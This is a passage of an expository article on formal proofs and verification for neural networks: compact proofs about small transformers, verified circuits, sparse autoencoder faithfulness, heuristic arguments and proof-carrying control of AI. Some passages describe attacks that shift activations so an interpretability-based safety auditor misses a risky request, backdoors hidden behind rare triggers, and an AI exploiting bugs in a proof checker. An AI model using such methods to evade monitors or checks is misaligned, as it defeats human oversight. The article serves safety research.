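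| Quadratic attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct effect | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof offers by far the best trade-off between computation and the accuracy it guarantees. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its lower bound on accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but its bound is another 25 points lower.

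At this size, the remaining proofs take about as many operations as the sub-cubic proof, and their bounds are lower. Their operation counts all still include the term v²d, because the researchers found no efficient way to bound the copying table without calculating it in full. Simplifying the other tables would save many more operations if someone solved that problem and the vocabulary were larger.

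### Understanding, cost and tightness

The table supports the claim that proofs requiring less computation need more understanding. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which is 64⁵ = 2³⁰ unexplained values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of five tables, three of size 64 × 64 and two of size 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴. Across the strategies, proofs that took less computation generally left fewer dimensions unexplained.

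Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, but part of it is close to true by definition, because a procedure that goes through fewer values will usually take fewer operations. The more informative result is that the shortcuts worked on all 151 networks, although the researchers had developed the explanation by studying one.

The researchers also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. Some strategies treat the attention table as a single simple piece, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. The researchers measured this accuracy by the ratio of the table's largest piece to the next largest, and compared it with the tightness of each network's bound. For the strategy with the clearest trend, networks with a ratio 100 higher had bounds about two percentage points tighter. The ratio accounted for 41%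 of the variation between networks, and for between 22% and 42% on the other versions of the task. The effect is modest, and much of the variation has some other cause.

Compact proofs might also help people understand a network. When the researchers replaced each row of the direct-effect table with the average row, the bound hardly changed, which shows that the direct effect depends little on the last number. But they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network.

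### Proof length as a grade for an explanation

Many explanations in interpretability rest on intuition, supported by ablations. A compact proof is like an ablation that sets the unexplained part of the network to its worst possible values, and it covers every input instead of a sample. An explanation has to be much more complete to pass this test.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out a framework for judging explanations in interpretability, notes that the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity. The method also works on explanations that researchers found in other ways. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a Topos Institute slide deck by Gross's team, says such a measure is useful in practice because people can optimise what they can measure. An AI system could then search for explanations of a network without a person judging each one.

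The grade has weaknesses, though. It consists of two numbers with no rule for trading one against the other, so a proof of 95% at 2²⁵ operations is neither better nor worse than a proof of 70% at 2²¹. Within each family of strategies, better understanding gave tighter bounds, but across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser ones. Gross and colleagues compare this to compressing a file, because a shorter description of the network leaves something out unless the network is exactly as simple as the explanation.

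A bound also depends on the mathematical skill of whoever writes the proof. When the researchers simplified the direct-effect table and used singular values to bound the error, the guaranteed accuracy was about 0.0003%. A more careful inequality raised it to 63.3%. That inequality holds for any matrices, so most of the improvement came from better mathematics rather than a better explanation of this network. Even a good explanation can produce a weak bound because of *structureless noise*, small errors that roughly cancel in practice but that a worst-case proof must treat as accumulating.

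Finally, the method doesn't reward finding a true fact that the proof doesn't need. The cubic proof reaches 95% without using the fact that attention rises with the size of the number. The researchers noticed that this rise is nearly linear, but none of their proofs at that stage required it to be. They concluded that they couldn't expect an automatic search for compact proofs to find this pattern.

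Gross and colleagues respond to doubts about larger models by arguing that these proofs are hard to write because networks are hard to understand. This is only partly convincing, because a single inequality changed the result so much. The grade is more useful for comparing explanations of the same network, since the task and the computation required for brute force are the same for each.

### Rival explanations of networks that combine permutations

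Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Gross advised the project and is one of the paper's four authors, so the comparison isn't an independent test of the method.

The task comes from group theory, the study of operations that can be combined and undone. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the network must output the single rearrangement x ⋆ y that has the same effect as both together. There are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

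These networks have no attention step. For each possible answer z, the network calculates

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where each term in the sum is the contribution of one *neuron*, and training sets the values of the functions uᵢ, lᵢ and rᵢ.

Two earlier studies explained such networks differently. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they left open how the neurons do the multiplication. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron deals with a class of rearrangements, called a *coset*, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. When the product of x and y isn't in that class, the neuron raises the scores of answers outside the class.

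Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of vectors in a small set, and every rearrangement of the five objects shuffles the vectors within that set. In the simplest case, the set has five vectors, one for each object, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 pairs.

This structure explains why the right answer gets the highest score. Let w = x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. If z is the right answer x ⋆ y, then w leaves every object where it is. For a circuit with five vectors, the formula reduces to

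score(z) = constant − Σ max(0, hᵢ − h_w(i))

The network in effect assigns each object i a number hᵢ. The object whose place i moves to is w(i). The score falls whenever w moves an object to the place of one with a lower number. The right answer moves nothing, so it has no penalty. If the five numbers are all different, any wrong answer moves at least one object to a lower number, because the objects that move can't all move to higher numbers.

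The explanation also accounts for an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn one kind of circuit much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the rare kind at least 100.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues wrote a *verifier* to test explanations. This program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. It works in four steps.

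1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

The real network must be right on every input counted in the last step, because the difference is too small to change the winner. As with the largest-number proofs, a false explanation can't produce a bound above the true accuracy.

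The new explanation means the second step needs very little computation. The idealised scores depend only on w, so they are the same for every input, apart from which answer gets which score. Running the idealised network once gives its margin on all 14,400 inputs. The whole verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. That saving has little practical use, but the gap widens for larger groups, because the computation needed for brute force grows with the cube of the group's size and the verifier's grows with the square.

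Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and applied two verifiers, one based on their own explanation and one based on cosets. The coset verifier returned 0% for every network. The verifier based on their explanation returned at least 95% for 45 of the 100. Its results were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others.

The researchers inspected the networks and found 45 that didn't fit their explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every neuron in a circuit varied, and these networks also performed slightly worse. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the 55 networks without either defect, the average bound was 91.7%. Without the proofs, the researchers might have believed that their explanation covered all 100 networks, since all of them had the properties described in the two earlier studies.

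Experiments had not exposed the gaps in the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways and found results that fitted it. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it intact. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks that add whole numbers modulo 53 and saw the same kinds of effect, even though 53 is prime and that group therefore has no cosets that a network could use in this way. The original results were therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although different results could have counted against it.

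Compact proofs have the opposite weakness. A bound near 100% is strong evidence that an explanation is nearly complete, but a bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false. The coset explanation describes individual neurons correctly but leaves out how they work together, so the verifier had to use worst-case assumptions about whatever was left out. Wu and colleagues, who built the verifier, acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

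## Obstacles to proofs about larger networks

The transformers that find the largest number consist of only a single attention step. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 124 million weights, yet is tiny by current standards. A proof about a model like GPT-2 must handle far more noise, layers that aren't simple multiplication, and thousands of overlapping patterns.

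### Noise that cancels in practice but not in a proof

Suppose a network scores the right answer 5 points above a wrong one before counting 10,000 small terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If each term is independently 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, their sum is usually about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 point in either direction. The chance that they wipe out the lead is then less than one in a million.

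A proof can't assume that the terms behave like coin flips. If it uses only the limit on each term, it must allow for all of them reducing the right answer's lead at once, by a total of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 points. It can then guarantee a lead of only 5 − 100 = −95 points, which is useless. This is the problem of structureless noise. Adding up the actual terms would solve this problem for one input, but the terms change with the input, so doing this for every input takes about as much work as brute force.

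The networks that find the largest number contain noise of this kind. Their table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and once the main pattern is removed from each matrix, the remainder looks almost random. Gross told Filan that deleting the remainder probably makes the network slightly more accurate, but a proof still has to bound it. The shortest proof one could hope for would read each weight about once, so it couldn't multiply the four matrices to measure the remainder.

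### Nonlinear layers

Multiplying matrices is feasible even in fairly large models, but the computation required rises steeply when a nonlinear operation comes between the matrices. Most transformers follow each attention step with a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a set of neurons that each compute a weighted sum and then apply a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

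If a layer only multiplies and adds, we can work out the effect of each part of its input separately and add the results. This fails with ReLU. If one part contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the output is ReLU(1) = 1, but the separate results add to 3 + 0 = 3. The effect of one part therefore depends on which others are present. A layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons, the number in each GPT-2 MLP, has up to 2³⁰⁷² combinations of neurons switched on and off.

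Gross and three colleagues had this problem with a network that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Some rectangles are too tall and others too short, and the errors mostly cancel. The researchers knew where the rectangles were but couldn't explain why the errors cancelled so well, so their bounds were loose.

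### Overlapping features

Researchers often interpret large models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers the model calculates for a particular input) as a combination of a few *features*. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and people label it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, but the activations at each position are vectors of only 768 numbers. At most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in that space, so the features must overlap. The dot product of two unit vectors measures their overlap. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of around 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in size.

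Certifying that every overlap is small means checking every pair of features, about 302 million in all, and each dot product takes 768 multiplications. A computer can do this for one layer, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. According to Gross, a much faster method for arbitrary vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

Even small overlaps between features can make a bound useless. If 100 features are active at equal strength and each pair overlaps by 0.036, the other 99 typically disturb any one feature by about 0.036 × √99 ≈ 0.36 of its strength. In the worst case, the disturbances add up to about 3.6 times its strength.

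### Turning crosscoders into proofs

People wrote the earlier compact proofs by hand, separately for each task. *Measuring nonlinear feature interactions* (Gross and Agrawal, 2025) proposed a recipe that would work for any model that has a *crosscoder*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on all of a model's layers together, so that one list of active features must reproduce the activations at every layer. It treats the layers together because a model may spread the computation of a single feature over two of them, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains.

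The theorem would bound the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the text in some dataset. The proof has four steps.

1. Store the list of active features for every token in the dataset.
2. Use the lists to reconstruct the last layer, and calculate what the loss would be if the reconstruction were exact.
3. Measure the error in the reconstruction of the first layer.
4. Bound how much this error can grow from layer to layer.

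The last step would take as much work as brute force if the proof repeated it for every token. Gross and Agrawal instead start by assuming that features don't interact, meaning that a layer's effect on a combination of features is the sum of its effects on each one. The proof then checks pairs of features and counts any interaction as error. With n features, this takes about n² runs of the model, however large the dataset is. For 24,576 features, n² is about 604 million, so the method saves work only on datasets with more tokens than that. Gross acknowledged to Filan that it might not take less work than brute force.

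The assumption is certainly false for real models. Gross and Agrawal give the example of a model completing "The first letter of January is". An attention step has to find the word "January", extract its first letter and move it to the end of the sentence. A crosscoder may have a feature for the letter J appearing in the output, but a list of features doesn't show the steps the model took to get from "January" to "J".

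*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), on which Gross is a corresponding author, reports the results of the plan. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 1,536 features on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. The error terms were too large to give a useful bound for the full model, though the bounds for a single MLP layer were not vacuous.

One obstacle is that errors can grow with depth. If the error at one layer is at most ε and the next layer magnifies it by at most a factor of K, the new error can be as large as Kε plus any error the next layer adds. With K = 2, twelve layers can multiply the original error by up to 4,096.

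The other part is interaction between features. At each neuron, the researchers kept the feature with the largest contribution and counted all the others as error. Suppose five features contribute 3, −2, 2, −2 and 1. The largest makes up 30% of the total absolute contribution, which was also the average share in ordinary crosscoders. The neuron's true output is ReLU(2) = 2 and the largest feature alone gives 3, so the actual error is 1. But the proof has to allow for an error of 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, the sum of the other four features' absolute contributions.

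This error term also measures how strongly features interact, so the researchers used it as a penalty when training new crosscoders. The largest feature's average share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% when reconstruction error increased by about 20%. In one test on the second layer, they deleted all but the largest feature at each neuron. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

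These improvements simplify the crosscoder but not the model. A stronger penalty halved the quality of the reconstruction in the second layer. The last layer's reconstruction was even worse. It scored 0.13, compared with above 0.9 in the first layer, on a scale where 1 is the original model's performance and 0 is its performance with the layer's features deleted.

### Circuits with guarantees

A more modest goal is to prove that a circuit accounts for the behaviour researchers attribute to it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replaced the usual ablation tests with three kinds of proof.

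- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's, for every input in a small neighbourhood of some chosen inputs.
- Patching robustness: the circuit's output stays within δ whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as each set of values could arise from some input in a given range.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in one of several senses.

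The proofs come from a *neural network verifier*, a tool that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. It works layer by layer, and its limits may be too wide but never too narrow. Such tools normally analyse one network, so Hadad and colleagues joined the full network and the circuit side by side into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

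They tested the method on four small image networks. Going by its layer sizes, the largest has about 270,000 weights. The circuits were made up of neurons or *filters*, small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. Each circuit had to match the network on three images and, in the certified version, on every image sufficiently close to them.

| Task | Parts in network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
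|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs of objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were all robust by construction and needed only a few more parts. Sampling took less than half a second, but it was a weak baseline because it checked only the three images themselves. A version that also tried small random changes to the images might have found better circuits. The results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their average values, between 33% and 63% passed the stricter check.

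The neighbourhoods were also very small. For the handwritten digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, too many for the circuits to explain much.

Minimality is harder to define than it looks. Suppose a network combines three parts by *exclusive or*, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One part equals x₂ and the other two both equal x₁. The result is x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any single part changes the result for some inputs, so the circuit seems minimal, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct.

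Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding parts to a good circuit never makes it bad, the usual procedure, which tries to remove each part in turn, ends with a circuit that would become bad if any group of parts were removed. They also gave conditions under which requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees that adding parts never makes a good circuit bad.

Finding the smallest possible circuit takes more work. The method looks for *blocking sets*, which are groups of parts from which every good circuit must contain at least one. If the search has found all the blocking sets, the smallest collection with at least one part from each is a smallest circuit. Stopping early still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size, and in some runs the circuits already found matched that limit.

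### A formal critique of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also applied network verifiers to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders and *transcoders*, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP's output. Researchers interpret a model by studying these substitute networks, so the accuracy of their interpretations is limited by how closely the substitutes match the model.

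The first experiment measured how much the active features could change under paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia articles, chose an ambiguous word in each, and reworded the text before it. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the largest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They used the *Jaccard index* to compare the 20 strongest features before and after each change. The index divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If 10 of the 20 features remain in the top 20, the index is 10/30, or about 0.33.

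| Model | Weights | Average overlap, one synonym | Average overlap, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.8 billion | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The table is for sparse autoencoders. Transcoders gave a higher overlap for GPT-2 and somewhat lower ones for the two Gemma models and Llama.

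These figures are less bad for interpretability than they look. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations for all the paraphrases and drew a box around them from the range of each coordinate. A search program then looked for the point inside the box where the features changed most. If two paraphrases gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which might not correspond to any sentence. With hundreds of coordinates, nearly all of the box could consist of points that match no sentence.

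The same problem affects the paper's main illustration, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" concerned biology, and an attack removed all four. A safety auditor who relied on those features might then approve the request. The box of permitted changes included replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the attack used a point in the box found by the search program, so the example doesn't show that any real rewording would fool the auditor.

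GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, so the features in a faithful description of its activations should sometimes change too. A stand-in whose features never changed would have perfect overlap but explain nothing about those activations.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly. They call a sparse autoencoder S *δ-equivalent* to the model on a set of activations if, for every h in the set, each coordinate of

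h − S(h)

lies between −δ and δ. For a transcoder T, the difference is MLP(h) − T(h). A smaller δ means a closer match. A search for bad points gives a lower limit on the best possible δ, and a verifier gives an upper limit.

The large number of features would normally make this check require a lot of computation. But a sparse autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer, with a matrix on either side. Once the verifier replaces the nonlinear layer with a linear approximation and an error allowance, it can merge everything into a single small matrix. For GPT-2, this cuts the computation by a factor of about 32, and the check takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

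The paper's only formal result about faithfulness is that this method is sound. If it accepts a value of δ for a box of activations, the mismatch is at most δ everywhere in the box. Lean checked the steps that Ladner and Althoff had added to an existing verifier. Despite the title, they didn't prove that faithful sparse autoencoders are impossible.

For GPT-2's layer 1, the verified mismatch was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that the attacks caused in the model's own activations. Both the verified mismatch and the lower limits on it grew in later layers, so the verifier's conservative estimates can't fully explain the increase. In Llama's layer 1, the median mismatch was between 0.055 and 0.225 for single synonyms, and between 0.187 and 1.935 for full rephrasings. For the full rephrasings, the verifier couldn't determine whether 131,037 of the 131,072 features would be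 on or off.

Retraining the stand-in for GPT-2's layer 6 with a method that penalises the size of the verified error reduced the bound by about 90%, to a median of roughly 50. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, though the autoencoder became slightly worse at reproducing ordinary sentences. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive everywhere in the box.

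Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. To cover a whole model, the researchers would have to show that every output a layer can produce lies inside the box they verified for the next layer. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small.

The lower limits rule out treating the tested autoencoders as exact stand-ins throughout these boxes. This is a serious problem for any safety check that relies on them against an attacker who can alter activations freely. The limits are weaker evidence about attackers who can only change the wording of a request, and they don't apply to methods that work from a model's own weights, such as the one Gross and colleagues used. Even a faithful autoencoder might have no feature for some dangerous behaviour.

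### Heuristic arguments

ARC, which funded the proofs about the largest-number networks, doesn't expect proof to work for large models. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof must account for every way that parts of a network might interact, including by accident, and that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For instance, one digit in ten of π seems to be 0, as we would expect of random digits, but this is extremely difficult to prove.

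ARC proposes *heuristic arguments*, which assume there is no structure until someone points some out. In the example with 10,000 small terms, a heuristic argument would treat the terms as independent and estimate that the right answer almost certainly wins. If someone then noticed that the terms all have the same sign for certain inputs, the estimate would change, whereas a proof never needs this kind of revision.

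ARC's heuristic argument for the largest-number network roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case for them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

ARC also suggests a way to grade such arguments, called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The grade is

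total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

and lower is better. The first part counts how many things in the explanation just happened to be true. The two parts play the same roles as a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so there is no need to decide how to trade one against the other.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, and its two halves meet at a final gate. Its output is true for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be false as true, so each true output adds one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

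| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with two random inputs outputs true three-quarters of the time, so the second row has 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits of surprise left. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of true to about 78%. That gain barely offsets the 15 extra bits. The last observation shows that one half is the exact negation of the other. Since "A or not A" is always true, no surprise remains, and the explanation is now a proof.

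In this case, ARC knew that a better explanation was unlikely, because it had built the circuit by generating one half at random and negating it. For a trained network, nobody knows how much structure is left to find. A heuristic argument could be badly wrong about a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it to appear only on a rare trigger. ARC hopes to reduce this risk by building the explanation alongside the model during training, so that the explanation can account for whatever the model learns. Gross and Agrawal wrote in 2025 that ARC was working on automating the search for such arguments.

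Gross thinks proofs for the structured parts of a network could be combined with estimates for the rest. Filan suggested a simple version of this: calculate a random sample of the entries in a large matrix product and, if they are small, infer that the others are too. Gross liked the idea but pointed out that several paths through a network can share the same matrix, so it isn't obvious how to combine the samples into a single guarantee.

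### Changing the network to suit the proof

Gross was more optimistic than ARC about proofs, if people are willing to change the model. For models as companies now train them, Gross expected proofs to be little more than brute force with some near-duplicate inputs merged, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. But Gross saw no fundamental obstacle to proofs about models retrained for the purpose, and thought the cost might be acceptable where the stakes are extremely high.

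Noise that does nothing is the easiest to remove, and in early 2025 Gross was advising projects that tried to suppress it by further training. Noise from other circuits is harder to remove because a signal that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another, so training can't just set it to zero. Gross suggests arranging the vectors systematically so that a formula gives an upper limit on their overlap, which would remove the need to check every pair.

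Some existing designs might also make proofs shorter. DeepSeek-V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. It has more than 600 billion weights, but Gross estimates that a proof about it might be comparable in length to one for a model with 40 billion.

The retraining results so far are for crosscoders and sparse autoencoders, not for the language models they describe. Ladner and Althoff propose retraining parts of the language model as well, so that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. They don't yet know whether this would make the bounds tight enough without making the model less capable.

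## Checking an AI system through its output or its internals

An organisation that wants to rely on an AI system can ask it for a program with a proof, and run only the program. It can also try to extract the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. Neither approach requires a proof about the system's weights. If the network itself has to stay in use, the organisation can try to prove properties of the network, or monitor its activations for signs of a mistake.

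### Proving the output

*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that it satisfies a given specification. The recipient checks the proof and runs the code only if the proof is valid, so it doesn't matter who wrote the code or the proof.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed controlling powerful AI by requiring a proof that its code meets a specification. The AI may discover the algorithm and write both the code and the proof. People decide on the specification, with help from AI, and the AI must not write the checker. However intelligent or deceptive the AI is, it can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. One checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of Python. But the checker must have no bugs that the AI could exploit, as the false disproof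 of the Collatz conjecture in Lean showed.

Jason Gross also prefers this approach, despite having led the work on compact proofs about small transformers. Gross told Filan that it makes "a lot more sense" to prove things about a model's outputs than about the model. The system should be as predictable as possible where the stakes are highest, so a general language model probably doesn't belong in its critical parts. The model can instead write a much smaller program for the task, and that program takes less computation to run and is easier to prove things about.

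Suppose a bank wants to block transfers that break its rules. If a language model judges each transfer, a proof that the rules are enforced has to cover everything the model might do with any text a customer could enter. The model could instead write a program that applies the rules, and then the proof only has to cover the program.

Gross's example of a useful theorem is that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code inside the browser could make it print without a click, so if the theorem is true, no web page can let an attacker run such code. Proving this one narrow property therefore rules out a class of attacks that the specification doesn't mention.

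This works only if the theorem has no exceptions, because if even one page could make the browser print without a click, an attacker would build it. The theorem also doesn't rule out lesser flaws, such as a bug that lets one website read another's passwords but not run arbitrary code.

Filan objected that some important jobs may need a system too messy to prove things about. Airliners still have pilots, and air traffic controllers still check that planes don't collide, apparently because people do these jobs better than any program that could be verified. Gross accepted that this might be true of some high-stakes work. A proof would then require other AI systems that understand the messy one well enough to explain why it behaves safely.

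### Safe programs without a proof

A gatekeeper that requires proofs will also reject some safe programs. For example, a program might run a calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever stops. This program is safe only if the calculation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could always determine whether such a calculation stops would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that vet AI agents.

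In practice this is less of a problem, because the gatekeeper can reject every program that comes without a proof. Some safe programs are then rejected, but every program the gatekeeper accepts meets the specification. A model can also write the program so that its proof is simple, as people do when they write a loop with an obvious invariant.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

A gatekeeper doesn't help if an attacker can run the same code on another machine. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that runs only code that has a valid proof, and *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks a formal condition before a device acts.

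Tegmark and Omohundro describe how requiring proofs of safety would stop a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it is safe for people. Chips in data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

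Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no approach weaker than formal proof can guarantee safety. Gödel's completeness theorem states that if a statement is true in every model of some axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find.

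This is correct in principle. If a finite machine can't reach an unsafe state, a list of all the states it can reach proves that. But a memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system can be safe even though nobody could write out the proof, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that an attacker could find a flaw. There is a similar gap for the transformers that pick the largest of twenty numbers, because their accuracy measured by sampling is well above what the practical proof guarantees.

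The argument also applies only to a machine's formal description. A DNA synthesiser with a faulty sensor could violate a property that holds for its description. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts of their plan don't exist yet, and list reliable sensors and tamper detection among the problems to solve.

### Turning a network back into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the verified systems to be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. They think networks are valuable mainly for learning. A small change to a network's weights causes a small change in its error, so training can improve the network gradually. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. This advantage no longer matters after training, so they suggest extracting the learned algorithm and running it as ordinary verified code.

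Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) tried the extraction step on simple networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector, called the hidden state, after each item.

Suppose, for example, that a recurrent network has learned to keep track of the largest number so far, with all numbers between 0 and 63. Its hidden state has to encode that number, so the hidden states should ideally fall into 64 groups. MIPS uses an *integer autoencoder* to describe the hidden states with whole numbers. This turns the network into a *finite state machine*, a table that gives the next state for every current state s and input x, here with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. *Symbolic regression* then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, such as max(s, x), and MIPS writes the result as Python code.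 The code would be essentially the loop in `Largest`, and the same invariant would prove it correct.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks. It solved 32, and GPT-4 solved 30 by writing programs in the usual way. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, so together they solved 43. This comparison is now dated, since current models write far harder programs than GPT-4 could. But MIPS got its programs from trained networks and used no code written by people, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody had published.

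### Decompiling transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to convert into programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation scores how relevant each position is to each other position, a second uses those scores to average information, and a third applies the same function at every position.

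Huang and colleagues proved that they can translate any transformer with GPT-2's general design into a program that gives exactly the same outputs. The theorem holds if a fixed linear operation can replace the step that rescales the vectors in each layer.

The exact program is far too long to read, however. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. Each layer has several attention steps, called *heads*, that run side by side. Each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and the layer's MLP adds one more. With H heads, n variables therefore become

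n + Hn + 1

With four heads, 2 variables become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which would give about 50 trillion variables.

The researchers therefore simplify the program. They remove connections that hardly affect the output and try to replace tables of learned numbers with simple rules such as "attend to positions with the same token". They call the simplified program faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the network at every position the network was trained to predict.

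For small transformers trained on formal tasks, the method often produced short, readable programs. One found the most common symbol by counting how often each symbol occurred, and another checked brackets by counting them. These programs came from networks that also worked on inputs longer than the ones they were trained on. The method found no simple program for networks that failed on longer inputs, which suggests that those networks rely on more complicated computations.

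If the program and the network match on only 90% of inputs, a proof about the program doesn't apply to the network. Even if the program is proved to check brackets perfectly, the network could be wrong on one input in ten. But if people discard the network and run the program instead, the proof covers the code they run. The proof requires a specification, which is easy to write for checking brackets but doesn't exist for translating a poem or holding a conversation.

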